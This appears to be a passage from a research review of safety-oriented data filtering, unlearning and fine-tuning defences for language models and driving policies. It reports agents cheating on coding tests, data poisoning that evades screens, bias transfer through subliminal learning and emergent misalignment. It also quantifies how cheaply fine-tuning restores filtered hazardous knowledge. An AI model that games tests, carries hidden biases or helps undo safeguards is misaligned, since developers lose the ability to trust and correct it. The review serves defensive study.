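A chess experiment also suggests that models regain suppressed knowledge much more easily than they learn it for the first time. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) never taught some models to reply to check, and taught others the skill before making them unlearn it. They then resumed training with no examples of replies to check. Within 12 steps, models that had unlearned the skill by one common method were putting 81% to 91% of the relevant probability on legal replies, while the models that had never learned it barely changed. When given the missing examples, the models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times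 as much data as the ones that had unlearned it.

The 305 million tokens are about 0.055% of the tokens used to pretrain the models, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that this isn't very large in absolute terms. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that a run of that length costs less than $100 in computing. They also interpret the result less favorably, as the amount of training needed to undo the filter rather than an amount the filter survives.

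The better defense of the result is that suitable training text is expensive. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the creators of WMDP spent over $200,000 on their datasets and questions, which cover fairly harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. An attacker who has to collect expert material could have to spend tens of thousands of dollars. But this protection depends on the removed material being hard to find, so it disappears when the material is a public database.

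*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) adds that removing information doesn't guarantee slow relearning, and that the measured advantage of the *Deep Ignorance* models can disappear in short tests.

### Handing the model what it never learned

Filtering stops a model from recalling a fact, but the model can still use that fact if a person or a search tool provides it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the summary.

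Circuit breaking is much better at this, because it interferes with the processing of harmful text wherever the text comes from. The researchers therefore combined the two:

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with example questions and answers | Partly held | Held better | Held |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous biology | Held longest | Failed much sooner | At least as good as filtering |
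| Answer supplied in the prompt | Failed | Held | Held |
| Fine-tuning, with the answer also supplied | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The combination also did better than filtering alone when the researchers tampered with the models' internal activity. But the last row matters most for open weights, since anyone who can fine-tune a model can also paste text into it.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little, because a person who can search for the dangerous material could read it themselves. That seems right for looking up a fact. The argument is weaker when a model can combine several papers and explain to a novice how they fit together, and models keep getting better at this.

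A company that keeps its weights private can make use of the same weakness. It could give the filtered model access to a restricted library only when a trusted scientist is using the model, which would provide two levels of access without training two models.

Besides filtering, the researchers trained models on false information about biological threats, but this didn't help much. The filtered models often scored higher on the dangerous questions afterward, possibly because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess.

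### Do larger models resist better?

Findings on how model size affects the recovery of filtered abilities appear contradictory. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining data to regain medical ability. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, however, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that larger filtered models resisted fine-tuning more strongly. Maiwald and colleagues also found that filtered abilities were harder to restore in larger models, though their models were trained on protein sequences instead of text.

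Much of the disagreement comes from what each group counted. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining data, so even a constant amount of fine-tuning would be a smaller share of that data as models grew. Roland and colleagues also gave larger models more pretraining data, but fine-tuned every model on the same half a million tokens, which had to make up for more pretraining in the larger models. Maiwald and colleagues gave all their models the same amount of pretraining, and the share needed for recovery rose with model size.

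*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) studied filtering with medical text. The smallest filtered model, with 113 million parameters, needed 0.13 million tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The largest, with 1.03 billion, needed 0.10 million. Because each token takes more computation to process in a larger model, the computation needed to undo the filter rose about sevenfold, while pretraining computation rose about 83-fold. The filter therefore looks stronger in the larger model if judged by the total computation needed to undo it, but much weaker if that computation is measured as a share of pretraining.

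The absolute cost to an attacker has so far been tiny. Maiwald and colleagues put it at under $80 for the largest protein model, which has 3 billion parameters. The protein sequences are public, so the attacker wouldn't have to pay for expert data either.

The figure of 0.10 million tokens is also hard to reconcile with the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. It is about the length of a novel, which is too little text to teach medicine. The figures probably differ because predicting medical articles depends partly on their style and vocabulary, which a model can learn quickly, whereas the questions in *Deep Ignorance* require particular facts. Estimates of tamper resistance may not be comparable across studies that measure recovery so differently.

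### What the remaining data teaches

Marosi and Antal explain why a filter can become more effective and easier to undo at the same time. Suppose a model trains on a fraction f of the examples of some skill, and let τ be how much the rest of its data teaches that skill, as a multiple of what the skill's own examples teach. Compared with a model that trained on all the examples and is equally good at everything else, its odds of getting the skill right are multiplied by

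$$\frac{f+\tau}{1+\tau}$$

If the remaining data teaches nothing about the skill, τ is zero and the odds are multiplied by f. That is the lookup table's answer for down-weighting with a perfect classifier. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 later, which gives these multipliers:

| Share of examples kept | Early in training | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
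| 0% | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.31 |

With all the examples removed, the model falls increasingly behind because the rest of the data doesn't teach as much as the examples would have. The formula fits chess closely, and also fits a 7-billion-parameter language model's knowledge of capital cities. It did not fit several other skills, and was far off on some, until the researchers adjusted it.

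Meanwhile, the model learns things that make the withheld skill easy to add later. Past a certain point in training, each time the fully trained model's odds rose by a factor of about 2.7, the data needed to teach that skill fell roughly tenfold for chess and web text, and fourfold for strings that describe molecules.

Filtering out a whole subject also gave protection that further training quickly weakened. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 97% of the text about Rust, a programming language, removed. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for the unfiltered model. Further training closed half of that gap with only 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. Rust was probably easy to learn because it resembles other programming languages, but hacking also resembles programming, so it may be similarly easy to learn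 after filtering.

### Can a model work out what the filter removed?

Filtering would fail without any attack if a capable model could infer the missing knowledge from hints. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) raised this possibility by fine-tuning a language model on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, even though no fine-tuning document had named it.

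The demonstration is a weaker challenge to filtering than it appears, because the model presumably already knew about Paris from pretraining and only had to recognize it. A filter would remove the corresponding harmful material from the pretraining data as well.

Marosi and Antal's chess experiment comes closer to a real test. They trained some models only on games without checks, then showed these models positions with the king in check. The models ranked the human player's move first among the legal replies in 65% to 68% of games, almost as often as models trained on all games (68% to 71%). The models trained without checks had still learned much of what makes a good reply to one.

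They were worse at distinguishing legal moves from illegal ones. One test used pairs of boards and two moves, one legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. The models had to rank the legal move higher on both boards. The smallest model did so for 65% of pairs and the largest for 78%, compared with 93% to 97% for fully trained models. The improvement with size is a bad sign for filtering, at least for skills that follow from other skills.

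In molecular notation, by contrast, a model that had never trained on the symbols that close a ring gave the right symbol a probability of 0.0004, so it hadn't inferred the convention. Once the examples were returned, two training steps raised the probability to 0.36.

Biology seems to offer fewer such shortcuts than chess. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viral proteins from the training data, their models got worse mainly at those families and didn't make up the loss from related ones. This supports the hypothesis from Thinking Machines that such knowledge comes from experiments rather than reasoning. But further training on data the filter had allowed restored between a third and two-thirds of the lost ability, depending on the test. Benign fine-tuning may therefore undo more of the filtering in a protein model than it did in *Deep Ignorance*.

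These models are all much smaller than the largest current ones, which can also reason at length before they answer. Rathi and Radford see an advantage in this reasoning, because a model that has to reconstruct dangerous knowledge step by step will write much of it down, giving a monitoring program more chances to detect it. But monitoring helps only if the developer still controls how the model runs.

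### Down-weighted data

The down-weighting studies in the earlier sections don't report what happens when someone tampers with the finished model. The best substitute again comes from chess, where Marosi and Antal found that giving every reply to check a weight of 0.1 had the same effect on the model's skill as keeping a random 10% of those replies at full weight.

If that equivalence holds more widely, the table above also applies to down-weighting, and the advantage of filtering grows as models improve. Compared with removing the examples, giving them a weight of 0.1 leaves the odds of the unwanted skill less than twice as high early in training, but almost eight times as high later.

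Relearning is also faster when a little of the data remains. Chess models trained with 3% of the replies left in needed a quarter as much further training to learn the skill as models trained with none. A developer who gives harmful examples a small weight instead of removing them probably loses much of the tamper resistance that removal would provide, though nobody seems to have measured this directly in a down-weighted model.

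### Labels that hold up, and labels that nobody has tested

Labeling harmful data can resist tampering as well as filtering does if the developer uses the labels to control which part of the network learns from each example. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of a network for biology. Text labeled as biology could change only that part, which they deleted after training.

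They tested this on a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took 92 million tokens, compared with 85 million after mild filtering, 92 million after strict filtering, and 13 million after RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also used. The method needed about 6% more computation to reach the same level of general knowledge.

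Roland and colleagues did something similar with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Their models remained similar to filtered ones at every size, both before and after fine-tuning. A single training run also produced versions for different users, with some modules removed, using about a fifth of the computation that five filtered models would need. But the model resists tampering only if the developer deletes the module before releasing the weights, so the public gets a model much like a filtered one.

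Glarou and Jaggi used labeled text differently, removing medical documents from ordinary pretraining and then regularly training the model to make some of them less likely. In a model with 1.03 billion parameters, undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as undoing filtering alone. General ability fell slightly, and performance on biology fell only a little more than it did under filtering.

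This is surprising, because their loss uses a plain negative weight, which pushes hardest on words the model already gives very low probability. They tried six gentler alternatives on small models, including one that stops pushing once a word is less likely than a random guess, and the plain version gave the best trade-off. They attribute this to the ordinary pretraining that continues in between, which keeps the rest of the model working. The excessive push may even help here, since an attacker has to reverse all of it.

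The advantage has limits. Two million tokens is only 0.01% of that model's pretraining. By the end of the attack, a model trained with token filtering had become as hard to attack on medical questions as that model. The method also worked much better with filtering than without, so it complements filtering more than it replaces it.

Masking harmful words while leaving them readable, as Wang and colleagues do with insults, seems to protect less well than removing them. In Rathi and Radford's tests on medical text, masking took about 3 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU, and removal took 13 times as much.

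None of the studies described here reports a tampering test of conditional training. Korbak and colleagues attacked their models only with prompts. Wang and colleagues warned that an attacker with the weights could change the marker. Harm tags reduced the damage from benign fine-tuning when Maini and colleagues combined them with SafeBeam, which anyone running the model can switch off.

The driving and robot studies report no tampering tests either. Deliberate attack is perhaps a smaller worry there than further training, because the company itself keeps training the policy on new recordings. Suppose a company carefully filters its first set of driving logs, then expands to a new city and trains on unfiltered logs from there. If 30% of the drivers in that city accelerate through yellow lights, a lookup table trained on the new logs for long enough will do so 30% of the time, no matter how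 well the first set was filtered. A network might keep its earlier behavior for longer, but the company would be unwise to rely on that.

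## What happens when the labels are wrong

The classifier in the yellow-light example flagged 90% of the unsafe acts and wrongly flagged only 5% of the safe ones. The table shows the share of unsafe acts in the finished policy when three worse classifiers label the same 100 cases. One catches only 60% of the unsafe acts, another wrongly flags 30% of the safe ones, and the third does both.

| Classifier | Unsafe acts flagged | Safe acts flagged | Down-weighting (0.2) | Filtering | Unlikelihood |
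|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27 of 30 | 3.5 of 70 | 11.1% | 4.3% | 6.5% |
| More missed harm | 18 of 30 | 3.5 of 70 | 18.8% | 15.3% | 15.5% |
| More false alarms | 27 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 13.6% | 5.8% | 24.0% |
| More of both | 18 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 22.7% | 19.7% | 33.0% |

Conditional training under the good marker again gives the same results as filtering.

Missed harm hurts every method, because the model trains on each unflagged unsafe act at full weight. False alarms hardly affect filtering here, since plenty of braking examples remain. But they badly damage unlikelihood training, because each wrongly flagged braking example pushes the model toward accelerating. In the last row, unlikelihood training does worse than plain cloning, which would give 30%. With two possible actions, it does worse than cloning whenever false alarms outnumber correct flags.

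According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were ones it was meant to catch. That imprecision is tolerable for filtering when good text is plentiful, but such labels would be a poor basis for a loss that pushes the model away from everything flagged.

The table is also based on the assumption that false alarms are spread evenly across safe driving. They can do more harm when they are concentrated on one kind. If three or four of the 70 braking drivers stopped hard to avoid a pedestrian, a classifier that labels hard braking as reckless could have a false-alarm rate of only 5%, yet filtering with it would delete every emergency stop.

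### Text about harm and text that does harm

Web filters make a similar systematic mistake because a page about suicide prevention uses many of the same words as a page that encourages suicide. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts pages into three groups: safe, topical (discussing harm neutrally, as a news report does) and toxic (promoting harm or helping someone do it).

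An estimated 6.8% of the pages in C4, the web collection that Longpre and colleagues filtered, are topical and 2.1% are toxic. In FineWeb, another large collection, the estimates are 10.6% and 3.9%. A filter that couldn't tell topical pages from toxic ones and removed both would discard about three useful pages for every toxic one.

To test classifiers, Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 web pages. They also used a public set of 1,680 short texts from OpenAI. The table gives each classifier's precision and recall on toxic text:

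| Classifier | Precision, web pages | Recall, web pages | Precision, short texts | Recall, short texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Llama Guard 3, best prompt | – | – | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4 Omni with detailed instructions | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| HarmFormer | – | – | 0.64 | 0.84 |

Perspective API, which many toxicity studies rely on, missed about half of the toxic pages. Mendu and colleagues trained a small model, HarmFormer, to copy GPT-4 Omni's labels so that they could afford to label a whole corpus. HarmFormer matched those labels well overall, but on hate and violence its precision was 0.59 and its recall 0.44. Most of its false positives were pages that only report a hateful statement or a violent event.

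The GPT-4 Omni scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers refined the instructions to do well on this kind of page. The same instructions worked badly with other models, and Gemma 2 caught only 23% of the toxic pages. Newer models would presumably do better, but running a large model over an entire pretraining corpus is expensive, as Chen and colleagues found with weapons information.

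Filtering with a word list takes little compute, but it flags text regardless of the writer's intent. The developers of C4 removed every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) found that "bitch", a word on lists of this kind, was common in a collection of historical newspapers, where it always meant a female dog or other animal. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied a list of hate-speech terms to recent web pages, and the most frequent matches included "slave" and "married to".

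Word lists also miss harm that people express in ordinary words. Mendu and colleagues estimate that toxic sexual content makes up 0.5% of C4, compared with 2.2% of the raw web crawl it comes from. But they estimate that pages promoting illegal activities are nearly as common in C4 (0.7%) as in the raw crawl (0.8%).

Older toxicity classifiers learned from modern web comments and can misjudge other kinds of text. Arnett and colleagues tried one on historical texts. It gave higher toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and was sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army".

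Classifiers also differ in what they flag as harmful. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three of them on the same sentences. Perspective API flagged 459, profanity-check 2,155, and a FastText classifier 2,649. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. A filter for writing quality can't replace these classifiers. One that removed 45% of the sentences kept 69% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

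### Whose writing the filters remove

Two 2021 studies, one by Welbl and colleagues and one by Xu and colleagues, found that making language models less toxic also made them worse at handling minority dialects and text that mentions minority groups. Arnett and colleagues cite other 2021 work showing that pornography filters also remove text by or about LGBTQ people and text in African American English. The likely cause is that abusive posts often name the groups they attack, so a classifier learns to treat those names as signs of abuse.

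Stranisci and Hardmeier checked whether newer filters have a similar problem. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each from August 2024 and found the people mentioned in them who have an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They then grouped these people by gender and by whether they had a Western or a post-colonial background. This is the percentage of mentions that four of the filters removed:

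| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscenity word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Profanity-check | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| FastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The first three filters removed text about women more often than text about men, in some cases by a factor of three or four. Some of these removals were intended, since the most frequently removed occupation among Western women was pornographic actor. But the filtered text still leaves less about women for a model to train on. Perspective API flagged the groups at almost equal rates, though it flagged very little overall.

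The study does not cover dialect, because it counts who appears in a text, not who wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier mention one team, the makers of the Dolma corpus, that tested its toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. Most teams give outsiders no way to run such a test. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones tend to describe their filters vaguely or not at all.

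Arnett and colleagues tried to reduce the damage from false alarms. Their classifier grades each text from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm, such as racial bias and violence. They told the language model that produced the training labels to judge a text by its attitude, not by the mere presence of slurs. Mildly harmful texts stay in the data with a content warning, and a language model rewrites the worst ones. So if the classifier wrongly gives a harmless page a low harm grade, the page gets an unnecessary warning but stays in the data. However, the researchers compared the labels with human judgments on only about 15 passages, and every language model they tried was too sensitive to descriptions of violence.

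### Few trusted drivers and many unknown ones

With driving logs, the labels often come from a classifier trained to tell a small trusted set from a large mixed one. Suppose there are 1,000 trusted steps and a million mixed ones, all weighted equally. A maneuver that makes up the same share of both sets then appears a thousand times as often in the mixed data, so the best-fitting classifier outputs about 0.001 for it when the output should be 0.5. A classifier that always answers "mixed" would be right 99.9% of the time.

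The developer can correct this bias by giving the two sets equal total weight, but that doesn't make up for the shortage of trusted data. If a maneuver makes up one in 1,000 steps of trusted driving, there is a 37% chance that it never appears in a trusted set of 1,000 steps (treating the steps as independent). The classifier will then tend to label it untrustworthy. There is also a 26% chance that it appears at least twice, which makes it look at least twice as typical of trusted drivers as it really is. Rare maneuvers, such as swerving around a fallen cyclist, are often important for safety.

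*How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* steadies the classifier with a second estimate. The researchers fit simple models to each dataset, one for how often each situation occurs and one for what the demonstrators do in it. Multiplying the two gives an estimated frequency for every step, p_E in the expert data and p_M in the mixed data. They then add a penalty to the classifier's loss:

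$$\left(d(s,a) - \frac{p_E(s,a)}{p_E(s,a)+p_M(s,a)}\right)^2$$

In tests on simulated robots, the classifier learned faster and more stably with this penalty, especially when expert data was scarce. But p_E comes from the same few expert recordings, so the penalty can smooth out noise but adds no information about maneuvers missing from those recordings.

DWBC and SafeDICE, the weighting methods described earlier, also need to know how much of the mixed data is good or bad, and the data often can't settle that. At the yellow light, 30% of all drivers accelerate, and the drivers labeled unsafe do so 75% of the time. Here are three possible explanations:

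| Unsafe drivers' share of the mixture | How often safe drivers must accelerate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 18.75% |
| 40% | 0% |

Each of these predicts the same recordings, so collecting more recordings would not help. The data only rules out shares above 40%, because safe drivers would then have to accelerate a negative fraction of the time. SafeDICE picks the largest share the data allows.

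A developer could estimate the share of unsafe trips by having people label a random sample. If 20 of 100 trips are unsafe, the share is about 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. SafeMIL and OSIL don't require the exact share, because they rely only on the unlabeled recordings being safer on average than the unsafe ones.

### Giving harm its own parameters

A filter protects a model only from the harmful examples it detects. Shilov and colleagues' method can also handle some harmful examples that nobody labeled. Examples labeled harmful change only a reserved part of the network, which the developer later deletes. For some examples confidently labeled harmless, the researchers switch that part off during training, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. All other examples, including any harmful ones the classifier missed, train the whole network as usual.

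Once the reserved part of the network has become good at a subject, further examples of that subject mostly adjust that part rather than the rest of the network, even if the labeling missed them. Researchers call this absorption. Shilov and colleagues found support for it when they measured which parameters unlabeled examples would change.

The method was tested on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish standing in for harmful text. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) was left unlabeled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabeled Spanish had leaked through. With a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. In the largest model, which had 64 million parameters, leakage stayed at or below 2%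 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabeled. Smaller models leaked more.

The tradeoff was slightly worse English. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabeled, the model's English was about as good as that of a filtered model that was 80% of the way through training.

Spanish is easy to target because almost every word differs from English. Biology in Wikipedia is harder to target because articles on medicine and chemistry contain a lot of it. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a strict filter that removed those neighboring subjects along with biology. Their method produced a model with less knowledge of biology and more knowledge of the neighboring subjects than the strict filter did.

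Roland and colleagues got a similar result with larger models when only half of the data had labels. They measured how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to match each model on the removed subjects. A lower percentage is better because it means the model performs worse on those subjects. The filtered model scored 85%, and the model with removable modules scored 60%. Neither figure is close to zero, partly because general language skill helps with any subject.

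Those experiments removed knowledge, but Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) also tried the method on behavior in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks. In half of the recordings, the agent cheated by passing the tests without doing the task as intended. The researchers labeled only a fifth of the cheating recordings, so filtering out the labeled ones still left cheating in 44% of the remaining recordings.

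They then tested the models on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt that explicitly asked for cheating. With the prompt, the model with removable parameters never cheated. A model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time, as did the original model before any fine-tuning. It is strange that a method using imperfect labels beat filtering with perfect ones. One possible reason is that the removable parameters made cheating more likely during training, so the remaining parameters learned to counteract them.

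Without the prompt, the advantage mostly disappears. Every method except plain training and filtering with the incomplete labels brought cheating below about 5%, including a negative weight on the labeled recordings. The success of negative weights makes sense in terms of the lookup table. Labeled cheating made up 10% of the data and unlabeled cheating about 40%, so a weight of −4, the strongest Ward and colleagues tried, would cancel the two. A developer who doesn't know how much of the harmful data is unlabeled can't choose the weight this way. Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method, so small differences between the methods mean little.

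The labeled recordings were also chosen at random, which probably makes absorption look better than it would be in practice, because the unlabeled cheating then looks just like the labeled cheating. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of harm, such as abuse in polite language. If those don't resemble anything it caught, there is less reason to expect the reserved part to absorb them.

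### Harm that no single example shows

All of this assumes that a sufficiently careful reader could label each example correctly. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a case where this assumption fails. They told a language model that it loved owls, had it continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. A second copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those numbers, often came to prefer owls too. No single list contained anything that would lead a person or a filter to remove it.

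Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that it depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, a common method that takes little compute, trains a small add-on to the model, and the add-on's rank limits how many directions it can change the model in. In their tests, the effect peaked at medium ranks and vanished when they trained all the model's parameters. It also depended on context. One model gave an answer containing "wolf" 50% of the time under the system prompt used in fine-tuning, but 13% without it, close to the original model's 9%.

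Feng, Springer and colleagues dispute the claim about rank in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). They point out that low ranks need higher learning rates, and when they tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest rank. After training on 25,800 lists from a model with a preference for cats, a model with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time, against 3% for a model with all its parameters trained. More data strengthened the effect, and with far more data, full training transferred the preference too. Full training is therefore safer on a small dataset but doesn't rule out the effect.

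Human driving logs and web pages don't come from a model with a hidden preference, but the risk arises when developers add text written by language models, as Maini and colleagues did with their rewritten pages and Tice and colleagues did with their stories about well-behaved AIs. Feng and colleagues also studied a method that creates no new text. It selects pairs of responses from an existing dataset according to how a biased model scores them, and training on the selected pairs can pass on the bias. In principle, a language model that filters human data could pass on a bias through its choices in the same way, though Feng and colleagues selected their pairs specifically to pass on the bias.

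The owl effect is strongest when both models start from the same base model. A variant called phantom transfer also works between different model families. The biased model answers ordinary requests, and a filter targeting that bias removes every answer that seems to hint at it. Training another model on the remaining answers still passes on the bias.

Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, showed that the bias is visible in the dataset as a whole. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences. Averaging cancels out random variation but keeps a consistent shift. If the bias shifts each answer by 5% of the normal variation between answers, guessing whether a single answer is biased is right about 51% of the time.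 Over 10,000 answers, the same shift is five times the standard error of the average.

Jürß and Liò then looked for the 20 topics closest to the average difference. When they knew which model had written the data, the 20 included a topic related to the true bias in 97% of cases and one related to a given wrong bias in 7%. When they didn't know, the figures were 57% and 11%. The method often finds only a general area, such as religion for a bias toward Catholicism, and it can't show whether the data is for or against the subject. They tested only datasets in which every answer came from the biased model. If only 1% of the answers had, the average difference would be a hundredth as large.

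Removing visibly bad behavior can fail in a similar way. Jürß and Liò cite a 2026 study by Dixit, who deleted every harmful action from recordings of AI agents and found that training a model on the rest increased its misbehavior as much as training on the full recordings did.

An attacker can exploit these gaps. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective, so a developer can't count on good examples to offset whatever a filter missed.

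## Whether labeled harm stays behind its label in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets often contain only a few thousand examples, so a batch of harmful ones that would be negligible in pretraining can make up much of the data. The damage can also spread far beyond the subject of the examples, an effect that Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model's output in conversations unrelated to code then included praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice.

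Behavior learned in one context can spread to others in a neural network because the contexts share parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied how this happens. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o that responds to quotes from morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice made this feature more active. Artificially raising its activation made the original model misbehave, and lowering it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

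Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from human text. Strengthening a malicious character makes the model more likely to write insecure code, which the training rewards, but it also makes the character's other bad behavior more likely.

### How much bad data it takes

The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned each model on 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 75% of the code answers were insecure, but with health advice it appeared when only 25% of the advice was wrong. The errors in the health advice were subtle, and across the researchers' datasets, subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than cartoonish ones.

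The feature for malicious characters became noticeably more active when just 5% of the data was bad, although the model still passed every behavioral test at that level. A developer could therefore monitor this feature as an early warning.

The misalignment was easy to repair, as measured by the same tests. After 35 small training steps on secure code, a model that the team had taken from training on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. The same number of steps on good health advice cut the rate to 0.5%.

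Such rates are hard to compare across studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that they depend on the judge and the scoring thresholds, and that fine-tuning can make a model less competent, which may look like misalignment. Models with the same score on the eight standard questions can misbehave in different ways.

### Dropping flagged answers or weighting their parts

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data need to handle harmful examples automatically. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) compares several ways to do this. The simplest is to run a guard model, a classifier for unsafe text, and delete every example it flags.

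The paper's own method applies the guard to each answer as it unfolds. After every few words, the guard estimates the probability V that the answer so far is safe. The loss for the words just added is then

$$V \times L_{\text{imitation}} + (1-V)\,\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{original}})$$

where λ is an adjustable constant. In a safe stretch, V is near 1 and the model imitates the text as usual. In an unsafe one, V is near 0, and training instead pulls the model toward what it would have said before fine-tuning. An answer that starts with a refusal and then explains the crime anyway gets different treatment in each part.

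The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on two datasets. One was entirely harmful, and the other combined nine parts math problems, one part harmful examples and one part trusted safe examples. The table shows the share of safe answers to a standard set of harmful requests, plus math accuracy:

| Treatment | Safe answers, harmful data only | Safe answers, mixed data | Math accuracy, mixed data |
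|---|---|---|---|
| Train on everything | 3.3% | 89.5% | 35.0% |
| Drop flagged examples | 79.2% | 94.2% | 35.6% |
| Weight each part by safety | 89.4% | 97.5% | 35.1% |

The first entry in the mixed-data column is dilution, which worked fairly well on this test. Filtering worked better and cost nothing in math.

The model stayed mostly safe with filtering (79.2%), even though every example that got past the filter was harmful, because it was safe to begin with and the few remaining examples changed it little. A model in pretraining has no existing safe behavior to preserve, so this result is weak evidence about filtering there.

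Filtering also worked much less well when the guard missed more harmful examples. The guard in the table missed 3% of them. With another guard that missed 18%, the share of safe answers fell by 23 points under filtering, compared with 4 points under the weighted method. When the researchers added a misleading ending to each harmful answer, the first guard missed 34% of them, and the model trained on the filtered data gave safe answers only 15% of the time.

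This is the best result so far for graded weights on text, but the new method both gives unsafe text less weight and pulls the model back toward its original behavior. The comparison with filtering doesn't show how much of the gain came from each.

The paper also proves that fine-tuning this way can raise the rate of harmful answers by at most √(2ε) plus the guard's worst miss rate, where ε is the average divergence from the original model. This guarantee is weak because any model that stays this close to the original satisfies it, however the developer trained it, and because at ε = 0.02 the first term alone allows a rise of 20 percentage points.

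### What dilution leaves behind

The tests so far used ordinary questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) also used questions that resembled the harmful training data, and dilution looked much less effective on those.

They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then added a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that told the model to format its answer as a Python string. With this prompt, 22.3% of answers were misaligned when insecure code made up 20% of the training data, and 25.0% when it made up 90%. The questions were still about things like making money quickly, so the misbehavior was as broad as before but needed a cue.

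The two rates are so close because harmless chat doesn't dilute the coding examples. All of them are insecure, whether insecure code makes up 20% or 90% of the data. Likewise, adding a thousand clips of highway driving doesn't dilute the examples of the four drivers who sped through the broken signals. The OpenAI researchers did dilute the coding examples by mixing insecure code with secure code, but they didn't test for misbehavior triggered by a coding cue.

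The cue can also be an everyday topic. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip.

Harmless training data worked much better when it came after the insecure code than when the two were mixed. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. With the coding cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, or roughly ten out of 2,400. Although insecure code made up more than a third of its fine-tuning data, this model gave misaligned answers far less often than the model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code.

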